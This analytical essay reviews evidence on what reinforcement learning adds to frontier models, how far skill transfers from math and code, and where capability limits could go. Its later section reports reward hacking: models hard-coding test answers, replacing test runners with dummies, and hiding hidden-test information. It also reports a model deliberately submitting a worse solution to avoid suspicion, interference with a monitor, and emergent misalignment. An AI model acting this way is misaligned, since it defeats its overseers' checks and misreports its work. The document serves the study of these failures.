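Experiments with small models don't show how much reinforcement learning has contributed to the most capable ones. Two companies that build those models have published better evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement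 learning, so if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come mostly from something other than pretraining.

Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026) gives the figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Better pretraining therefore accompanied a gain of 10 points over GPT-4o, while o3 gained 22 points with hardly any change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

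In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't show that training on mathematics and code alone was responsible. Kaplan notes that the reinforcement learning stage also teaches models to solve science problems and to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of the 22 points came from each kind of training.

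Unlike GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are also reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from the extra computation they do for each question. The effect of this computation is hard to separate from the effect of training, because reinforcement learning taught the models to use it well. Giving GPT-4o more computation per question would provide some of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

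The losses are also imperfect measurements. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured them on text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Two models that predict code equally well could differ in their knowledge of history. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and that the losses may not correct for this. That could affect comparisons with GPT-4, but matters less for comparisons among GPT-4o and its successors if they split text the same way. Anthropic measures loss on different data, so the Claude figures are comparable only with each other.

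Changes in the pace of AI progress fit the same explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The match is not exact, since OpenAI did not release its reasoning model o1 until September. Later, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looked at each company separately and found that progress sped up by a factor of about two at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. This could mean that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, though others credit its acceleration to coding agents that help to build new models.

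Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from steps after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The equal-loss comparison therefore covers a period when reinforcement learning produced most of the gains, and the newest models may owe a larger share of their ability to pretraining.

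### Creating ability or drawing it out

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it had trained largely by reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The model made this method famous, though newer models have since overtaken it. According to Yue and colleagues, many people then believed that models trained this way develop new ways of reasoning on their own, such as reflecting on and refining their work. The researchers suspected that the pretrained models could already reason this way and that the training only made them do it more often.

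Pachocki takes a similar view of AI in general. He writes that developers' methods are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large amount of text.

Yue and colleagues tested their suspicion with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

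1 − (1 − p)^k.

The same formula applies to wrong answers that slip past a checker, except that here a single success is desirable. A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time before training, and afterwards solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rises from 10% to 45%. But with 64 attempts per problem (pass@64), the untrained model will almost certainly solve both and the trained model only one. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k for a large k is closer to a measure of which problems it can solve at all.

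Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, versions trained with reinforcement learning did better on one attempt, but the pretrained versions overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Tests with code and visual problems gave similar results, although the coding models had received some instruction training before the reinforcement learning.

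One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. The criticism is fair, but guessing can't explain all of the pretrained model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 very hard school-level problems that it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Passing a full set of coding tests by luck is also nearly impossible.

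Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) continued a run for 2,000 steps after it seemed to have stopped improving. Accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even when the marking ignored faulty formatting, which looks like a real but modest gain in reasoning. The paper also supports Yue and colleagues. A small model solved 29 school-level problems after reinforcement learning that it had got wrong before, but the original model could also solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

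The order of the problems may matter as much as the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning left pass@256 slightly below the pretrained model's on average. A curriculum based on which problems the model could already solve raised pass@256 above the pretrained level, and the model solved some problems it had failed to solve in 256 attempts. This is plausible because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Training on easier problems may improve the model until it sometimes solves the harder one and can begin to learn from it.

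### When reliable steps become a new ability

A stronger argument that training creates new ability comes from problems with many steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time. It completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, about 0.24%. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, about 17%. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

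To test this, they invented algebraic systems that models could not have seen in pretraining, trained models only on single operations, and then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training improved the models' average performance but made them worse at some problems, which fits the losses that Yue and colleagues had observed.

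Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new ability, but much of their disagreement with Yue and colleagues is about what counts as ability. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 27% chance of solving it within 128 attempts, so a test with 128 attempts would usually suggest that the model lacked the ability. With 1,000 attempts, its chance would be 91%. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a model typing at random would eventually solve any problem, so any test of this kind needs a limit on the number of attempts, and the result can depend on that limit.

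Multiplying probabilities also assumes that the model knows which steps to take. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models which had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems that required both, and that success stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning increased the number of sub-problems a model could link from two to as many as five when earlier training had included some linked problems. Without those examples, the model did not improve, even though it could do each part. The chains in Wang and colleagues' experiment may have been easier because the expression showed the model what to combine.

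Tool use could be different again, because an agent gets new information as it works. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions, such as the nationality of a particular film's director, needed one search to find out what to search for next. With 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the original solved 77. Zhai and colleagues say that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do. This result is suggestive at best, because the trained model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time by chance if training made no difference.

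Most of these experiments used models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, and much less training than a leading company would use. It is very unlikely that repeatedly sampling a pretrained model could have produced the 17-million-line Riemann proof, because each additional step adds another chance of failure. In practice, then, later training probably does create abilities. The component skills still seem to come largely from pretraining, and reinforcement learning makes them reliable enough to combine.

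### Where a capability limit should go

If reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining left in the model, developers would have to limit capabilities during pretraining, either by filtering the training text or by making the pretrained model weaker in general. Leaving hacking tasks out of reinforcement learning would produce a model that hacks less reliably, but somebody with the weights could draw the ability out later, and this may not take much work. The single word "Alright" recovered a third of the improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiment without any training, and Wang and colleagues trained their models for only 100 steps.

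If reinforcement learning creates the ability, a developer could pretrain a model on almost everything, which keeps its broad knowledge, and then limit which tasks the model practises and for how long. Pretraining would give the model knowledge of networks and how people attack them, but not the ability to carry out a long attack. Limiting pretraining alone would then miss a large part of the danger, as the scores of GPT-4o and o3 suggest.

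How much an increase in reliability matters also depends on what the ability is for. Someone who wants a proof can let a weak model try 1,000 times and keep an attempt that passes the checker, so a pretrained model with a small chance of success is already useful for checkable tasks. An intruder in a bank's network may get only one attempt before an alarm goes off, and someone who asks for 1,000 plans for a political campaign has no checker to pick out the good one. For tasks like these, an increase in reliability from 1% to 60% matters a great deal, whether or not anyone calls it a new ability.

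On balance, the evidence supports limiting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Limits on reinforcement learning could keep a model from becoming a reliable agent, but they are probably easier to undo than limits on pretraining, because anyone with the weights can do the missing training. Developers would also need to control distillation, in which one model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model still performed well above its pretrained starting point when both had many attempts at each problem, while models trained by reinforcement learning did not. Distillation could therefore give a weak model abilities that it had not gained from its own pretraining and reinforcement learning.

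## How far skill from mathematics and code transfers

A developer who leaves hacking and political strategy out of reinforcement learning gains little if training on proofs and code builds those abilities anyway. Improvement on kinds of task that the model did not train on is called transfer. Comparing GPT-4o with o3 can't separate the effects of different subjects, so researchers have trained small open models on one subject at a time and tested them on others.

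### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating correct solutions from a stronger model. Both became far better at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, the original model scored 13%, the reinforcement learning copy 56% and the imitation copy 52%.

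The copies diverged on other subjects. The reinforcement learning copy rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a set of programming problems, while the imitation copy fell to 21.9%. Both improved on graduate-level science questions. On a test of following instructions about answer format, the reinforcement learning copy stayed at about 70% and the imitation copy fell to 42%.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes the odds of things a model already writes, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's words, even where they don't belong. Huan and colleagues asked both copies to write an email telling a boss that the user was quitting, then counted the tokens that the pretrained model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the answer from the copy trained by reinforcement learning and 158 in the answer from the copy trained by imitation. Many of the 158 were words that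 are useful in a proof but out of place in a resignation email, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

To measure transfer, they used an index based on relative gains, so that a score that rises from 10% to 30% counts as a gain of 2:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) ÷ (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

For the reinforcement learning copy, the index was about 80 for other reasoning tests and 29 for tests that need little reasoning. About 87% of the gain behind the first figure came from one of its four tests, a planning test on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the index would be about 15. The imitation copy did even better at planning, so the pretrained model may have scored low partly for some simple reason, such as not giving its answers in the expected form.

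*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning and found much less transfer. On average, the training raised scores by 2.9 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One coding model with 7 billion weights gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-weight version gained about 25 points on code and 24 elsewhere.

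Different developers had trained these models in different ways, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on 40,000 examples each. The first copy was given mathematics problems, the second coding problems and the third questions that depend more on knowledge. Training on mathematics also improved coding, while training on coding helped mathematics less reliably. Both kinds of training made the model worse at a group of tests that included medicine, law and finance. The third copy improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it was trained on, which Hu and colleagues attributed to how little such questions have in common.

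These losses aren't inevitable. The same mathematics training raised the scores of a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, by 6.5 points in mathematics and by a small but statistically significant 1.4 points elsewhere.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had hardly learned to reason at length, while the small model in *Breaking Barriers* had already learned to do so by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The first experiment therefore measures what a model gains from its first serious practice at reasoning, and the second measures what it gains from further practice. The papers also agree about medicine, since Huan and colleagues' model improved by only 2.6 points on a test of healthcare questions. This makes sense, because practice at mathematics doesn't teach a model which drugs interact.

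### Subjects that need their own practice

Mathematics and code probably help each other because they share many steps. A proof by cases and a program with several branches both have to cover every possibility, and both go wrong if a variable changes its meaning halfway through. Transfer also seems to depend on how well the model already knows the subject it transfers to.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables, and "simulation" (working out what a program does without running it). They trained copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on a different subject, but improved at logic,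 simulation and tables mainly when trained on problems of the same kind.

Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning draws that knowledge out. If they are right, a developer can't predict transfer just by comparing two kinds of task. Practice at one task could improve a model's performance in a quite different subject if its pretraining text covered that subject heavily.

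Transfer also depended on how hard the problems were. Training mostly on hard mathematics problems, rather than on a mixture of easy and hard ones, raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on all six subjects together worked about as well in each subject as training on that subject alone, and sometimes better, although the combined set was six times as large.

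Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) report the least consistent results in *Can One Domain Help Others?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, Countdown-style number puzzles, or code. The table gives the percentage of problems that the pretrained model solved before and after each kind of training. MBPP is another set of short programming tasks. In Knights and Knaves, the solver must work out who is lying, and in a zebra puzzle, who lives in which house.

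| Test | Before training | After competition mathematics | After Countdown | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 56.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 50.8 |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.1 | 82.0 | 23.8 | 80.5 |
| MBPP (code) | 64.8 | 39.2 | 35.4 | 67.4 |
| Knights and Knaves | 17.9 | 26.7 | 21.4 | 13.9 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3 | 21.5 | 21.1 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics helps with puzzles and hurts coding. The claim about puzzles looks right for Knights and Knaves, though the gains are modest. The claim about coding is doubtful for competition mathematics, which raised the HumanEval score by 12 points and lowered the MBPP score by 26. A model that had become worse at programming would probably do worse on both. The MBPP questions came with three worked examples and the HumanEval questions with none, so the trained model may have become worse at copying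 the format of an example.

Format probably also explains the gain on zebra puzzles. Practice at code appears to have raised the score from almost nothing to 31%, but a version of the same model that had learned to follow instructions, with no practice at code, scored 31.5%. Perhaps the pretrained model could already solve these puzzles but failed to format its answers properly. Li and colleagues blame inconsistent formatting for the points that the code-trained model lost in other subjects.

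The effects were much smaller when training started from the instruction-following version of the model. Countdown practice lowered its average coding score by 2 points instead of 38, and coding practice raised its MATH500 score from 69% to 72%. Commercial models have also learned to follow instructions, so these figures are probably a better guide to them.

### Puzzles nobody has seen before

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of more than 100 programs that check answers to problems they newly generate, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on one category at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks, which involve carrying out a procedure such as a search, raised the model's score on algebra from 24% to 53% and on geometry from 1% to 23%. Training on algebra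 raised its arithmetic score from 30% to 46%, but it left the games score almost unchanged and slightly lowered the score on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids.

In *GLYPHBENCH*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) also used Reasoning Gym to compare training on mathematics with training on code. They trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 mathematics problems and another on 100 coding problems, then tested both on 3,100 Reasoning Gym problems. The original model solved 56.0%, the mathematics copy 62.3% and the code copy 59.0%. A third copy, trained on 100 simple video games, solved 63.5%.

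The order of the three copies is uncertain because each comes from a single training run, and the mathematics copy beat the games copy when the limit on answer length was shorter. Some of the improvement may also come from finishing answers within the limit more often. The original model ran out of room on 22.6% of its attempts. Practice at games cut this to 6.5%, and practice at mathematics and code also reduced it. Writing more concise answers could help in almost any subject, but it is a smaller achievement than learning to reason better.

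Gains on puzzles don't guarantee gains at practical work. The copy trained on games did no better than the original model on competition mathematics. On a test of repairing real software, it scored 7.2% and the original scored 9.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### From small models to the largest

The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion weights, and leading companies train on far more problems of far more kinds. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how far skill from mathematics and code transfers.

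Experiments that train a model on a narrow set of problems probably underestimate transfer. A model that sees only Countdown puzzles can earn its reward with tricks that work only for Countdown. If it also has to repair software, prove theorems and read tables, those tricks help much less, and general habits like checking a result help more. In *Breaking Barriers*, the gap between mathematics and other subjects widened as training went on, and then levelled off. Long training on a narrow set of problems may therefore reduce transfer, but leading companies have good reason to use a varied set.

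The effect of model size is less clear. Cheng and colleagues saw almost the same pattern in a model with 32 billion weights as in one with 7 billion, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more in the subjects they had practised than in others. Neither result suggests that size alone makes skill transfer to other subjects. But a much larger model knows more about law and medicine, so better reasoning would have more knowledge to draw on.

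Other features of the experiments make transfer look larger than it is. Small pretrained models often start with very low scores because they ramble or answer in the wrong format, and almost any training fixes that. A leading company's model already answers properly, so it can't gain those points.

Contamination is a further problem. If a test's questions and answers were in the pretraining text, later training on something else may bring out the memorised answers. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong, while other families of models improved much less. Most of the experiments above used Qwen models. Stojanovski and colleagues also gave similar mathematics practice to a Qwen model and a Llama model of about the same size. On MATH, a widely used test, the Qwen model rose from 48.5% to 58.2% and the Llama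 model from 45.1% to 46.2%. This difference could have other causes, but the possibility of contamination makes an improvement on an old mathematics test rather weak evidence of transfer.

### From coding to other work by agents

Most of these experiments trained models to answer questions. For the safety of a restricted model, it matters more whether training on long coding projects builds agentic skill that carries over to other kinds of tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) points out that few public environments exist for testing this. Two of the most relevant experiments come from Surge AI, a company that makes training tasks and so has an interest in showing that they work.

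In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of them the model had to change real software, and in the other 700 it had to produce something specific at a computer terminal. The reward for changing software was the fraction of the requested features that worked, but it dropped to zero if the changes made any test fail that had passed before.

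The model improved on all six outside tests it was given. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers system administration, data science and security as well as programming, its score rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where the projects are complete systems that can take an expert hundreds of hours to build, it completed 5 of 20 projects instead of 1. It also improved on both tests that ran it in different software from that used in training, so it had learned more than how to operate one set of tools.

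Mehta and colleagues read through the model's work on one of the tests to find out what had changed. Most of the original model's failures were near misses, and a typical failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. On tasks that only the trained model solved, it kept track of every requirement and tested its work against the request instead of its own assumptions. They conclude that it mainly learned a way of finishing work, rather than new facts about software. However, all six tests were in software or at a terminal, so the experiment can't show whether the model would use these habits in other kinds of work, such as organising a conference.

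The other experiment tested transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to programming. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 363 office tasks using documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved programming, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of difficult software repairs, rose by 5.8 points. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test of its work nearly doubled.

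Ritchie and colleagues think that long tasks of any kind teach an agent to keep track of its goals and check its progress. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they haven't shown it caused the transfer from office work to coding. To test this, they would need to compare the model with a copy that had practised equally on short office tasks. Their result also doesn't prove that skill transfers from coding to office work, since transfer can be stronger in one direction. Hu and colleagues, for example, found more transfer from mathematics to code than the reverse.

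A developer who trained a model only on checkable tasks could still have used these 363, because each came with a program that scored the final documents and calendars.

### Hacking in Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known case of apparent transfer in a leading model is Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected companies because of its great skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

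Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities. It called them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and added that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities, also credited the model's autonomy and sophisticated reasoning when he spoke to Axios.

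*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, states that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. A company could truthfully say that it never set out to train a hacker even if its coding tasks included repairing security flaws and its pretraining text included thousands of articles about attacks. A programmer repairing a flaw that lets an outsider overwrite a program's memory has to work out which input triggers it, and an attacker needs to know the same thing.

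Evidence from outside the company supports the claimed ability more strongly than the explanation for it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. AISI described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

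In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence, partly in response to sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. It concluded that the jump in writing exploits was real and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because the companies with access had also begun to spend much more on looking for them.

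This difference fits Anthropic's explanation fairly well. Turning a known flaw into a working exploit is a long programming task in which each attempt can be tested by running it, so it closely resembles what a coding agent practises. General improvement should also show up in other subjects, and Anthropic did report a large improvement over its previous best model on many tests unrelated to hacking. Secret training in security could also have produced the exploits, but it would not explain the gains on those other tests.

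Nobody has retrained the same model without the coding practice, which would settle the question. Even so, Anthropic had no obvious reason to understate deliberate training, and its account agrees with what Mehta and colleagues saw on a smaller scale. A developer should therefore expect strong coding practice to produce hacking ability, even if no task mentions hacking. Preventing that would take an additional measure, such as filtering hacking material out of the training text.

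Hacking is very similar to programming, though. An exploit is a program, and the computers it targets are full of code written by other people. Mythos Preview is good evidence that training a model in one skill also teaches it closely related skills, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model could do something very different.

### Paid work in many fields

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on work more distant from mathematics and code. The agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement.

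Models have become much more broadly useful in a year, and a model that a developer restricts to proofs can also do much of a freelancer's work. But the index can't show that training on mathematics and code caused the improvement. Over the same year, pretraining improved quickly and companies gave their agents better tools. Companies may also have trained models directly on design, office work and other freelance tasks, in which case the improvement would be ordinary learning rather than transfer. The same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All three models are excellent at programming, so something besides programming skill probably accounts for much of the difference in scores.

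Coding skill can also help with tasks in other fields without transferring in the usual sense. An agent can draw a floor plan, edit a video or clean up a spreadsheet by writing a program to do it. The distinction matters little for safety, because an agent that can write and run programs can use them in any field where the work is done on computers.

### Near and distant abilities

The evidence for transfer is strongest when the new task involves the same kind of work as the old one, and weakest for subjects that depend on specialised knowledge. Practice at mathematics often helps with code and some logic puzzles, and practice on long coding projects helps with other long computer tasks, very probably including hacking. In the small experiments, practice at mathematics and code did little to improve performance in medicine and seemed to make some models slightly worse at law and finance.

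None of these experiments tested persuasion or political strategy, the abilities at issue in *If Anyone Builds It*'s example of an AI that lobbies politicians. Cheng and colleagues' explanation gives some reason for concern, since pretraining text is full of arguments, negotiations and gossip that a model with better reasoning might draw on. But no automatic check shows a model in training which argument would have persuaded a wary minister, and practice at proofs doesn't supply that information. It would be rash to assume that a model trained this way is either an expert at persuasion or harmless.

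Even if skill from mathematics and code did not transfer to other tasks, a model would not be narrow, because it would still have what it learned in pretraining. A developer who relied on training only with mathematics and code to keep a model narrow would have to test the finished model for each dangerous ability, and should expect it to be able to hack after so much practice at coding.

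## Cheating learned on checkable tasks

Training on checkable tasks affects what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes the check, including answers the designers didn't want if the check is flawed. When a model earns a high score through such a flaw without doing the intended task, researchers call it reward hacking.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that counts the days between two dates, and tests it on five pairs of dates. One attempt calculates the number of days using the rules of the calendar, including leap years. Another lists the five pairs with their answers and returns zero for any other dates. Both pass every test, so both score 1, and training makes both kinds of program more likely.

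On hard problems, training can favour cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 5% of its attempts at a problem, and cheating passes 90% of the time while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. Honest successes then make up 9.5% of all attempts and successful cheats 4.5%. Cheating therefore accounts for about a third of the attempts that training rewards, and for all of them if the problem is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed.

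### How models cheat

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on programming tasks with exploitable checks. In one large group of tasks, Kimi's most common cheat was to write the expected answers into its program, as in the example of the dates. GPT-OSS more often overwrote the tests, or found the file with the expected answers and returned them. When the task was to write a compression program, one trick was to save the data uncompressed in a separate file and return a short string. The decompression program then read the data from that file.

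Yudelson and Ivanov designed these tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. They replaced the software that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

GPT-OSS usually reasoned about the problem, wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then planned how. Kimi never wrote that it was going to cheat, so someone who only checked its written reasoning for such statements would have missed the cheating.

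More capable models cheat too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several companies. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that accessed the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

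### Whether cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which learning to cheat on coding tests also made a model dishonest or hostile in other situations, which is a much worse problem than the cheating itself.

The study used real coding environments from the training of Anthropic's models. An environment consists of a task, the software the model works in, and the check that scores its work. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover the cheats by itself, so the researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described the cheats, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for using them.

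Anthropic then gave the model six tests for other misconduct, including pretending to share its developers' aims, sabotaging work, cooperating with people who had malicious plans, and interfering with a system that monitored it. The misconduct was strong and consistent across all six tests, although training had rewarded the model only for passing coding tasks.

Three changes to training reduced it. One was preventing the cheating itself, and another was adding safety training based on human feedback in a wide variety of situations. The third, "inoculation prompting", is telling the model during training that it is allowed to exploit the check. The model may still cheat, but it no longer disobeys anyone by doing so, so it gets less practice at acting against people's wishes.

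Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. AISI used open models and easier-to-memorise cheats. Its models learned to cheat consistently, but other misconduct appeared in only some models and training runs. Even the worst affected scored only about 4–12% on an overall measure.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models no documents about cheating and let them discover it through reinforcement learning alone. Before and after training, both models scored about zero on the same six tests, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with the monitor. The researchers also tried to provoke wider misconduct by telling the models partway through training that cheating was evil and they must never do it. The models briefly cheated less, then went back to it, and their scores on the misconduct tests hardly changed.

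Both models became broadly misaligned when they trained by imitation, so they are not immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the invented documents matter because they may teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait of a malicious character. Without the documents, the model may just learn a set of useful tricks. This seems plausible, but they admit that they may simply have trained for too short a time, and their environments were probably less realistic than Anthropic's.

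Cheating did spread to new tests. In one, a model could speed up its calculations by using more processors than it was allowed, and GPT-OSS became steadily more willing to exploit this as its training on other tasks went on. But both models often gave up after one trick, or didn't look for a flaw they could easily have exploited. The evidence so far suggests that training on flawed checks makes a model likely to cheat on similar tasks, and that worse misconduct depends on details of the training that researchers don't yet understand.

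### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also seek a high score without cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score highly and acts on it. For example, a model might notice that it could write the expected test answers into its program, decide that the grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. It has done what its developers wanted, but might cheat if the grader were weaker. Conversely, an AI can reward hack without seeking reward. One AI in a boat-racing game spun round to collect points instead of racing, though it had no concept of reward.

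Reward-seeking is hard to detect because an honest model and a reward-seeker behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, told them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (versions saved partway through training) from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

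They then trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Putting this information in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

In the main test of honesty, the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish a coding task only by breaking it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

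The clearest change between the two checkpoints was in how far a belief about the grader could alter the model's behaviour. The later model had not necessarily become much more dishonest in general. Before reading any of the documents, it already broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case, and the earlier checkpoint also broke it much more often before reading them than after.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless questions of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or a more compact expression. Here they measured the gap in log-odds, because a percentage that is already near 0 or 100 has little room to move:

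gap = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

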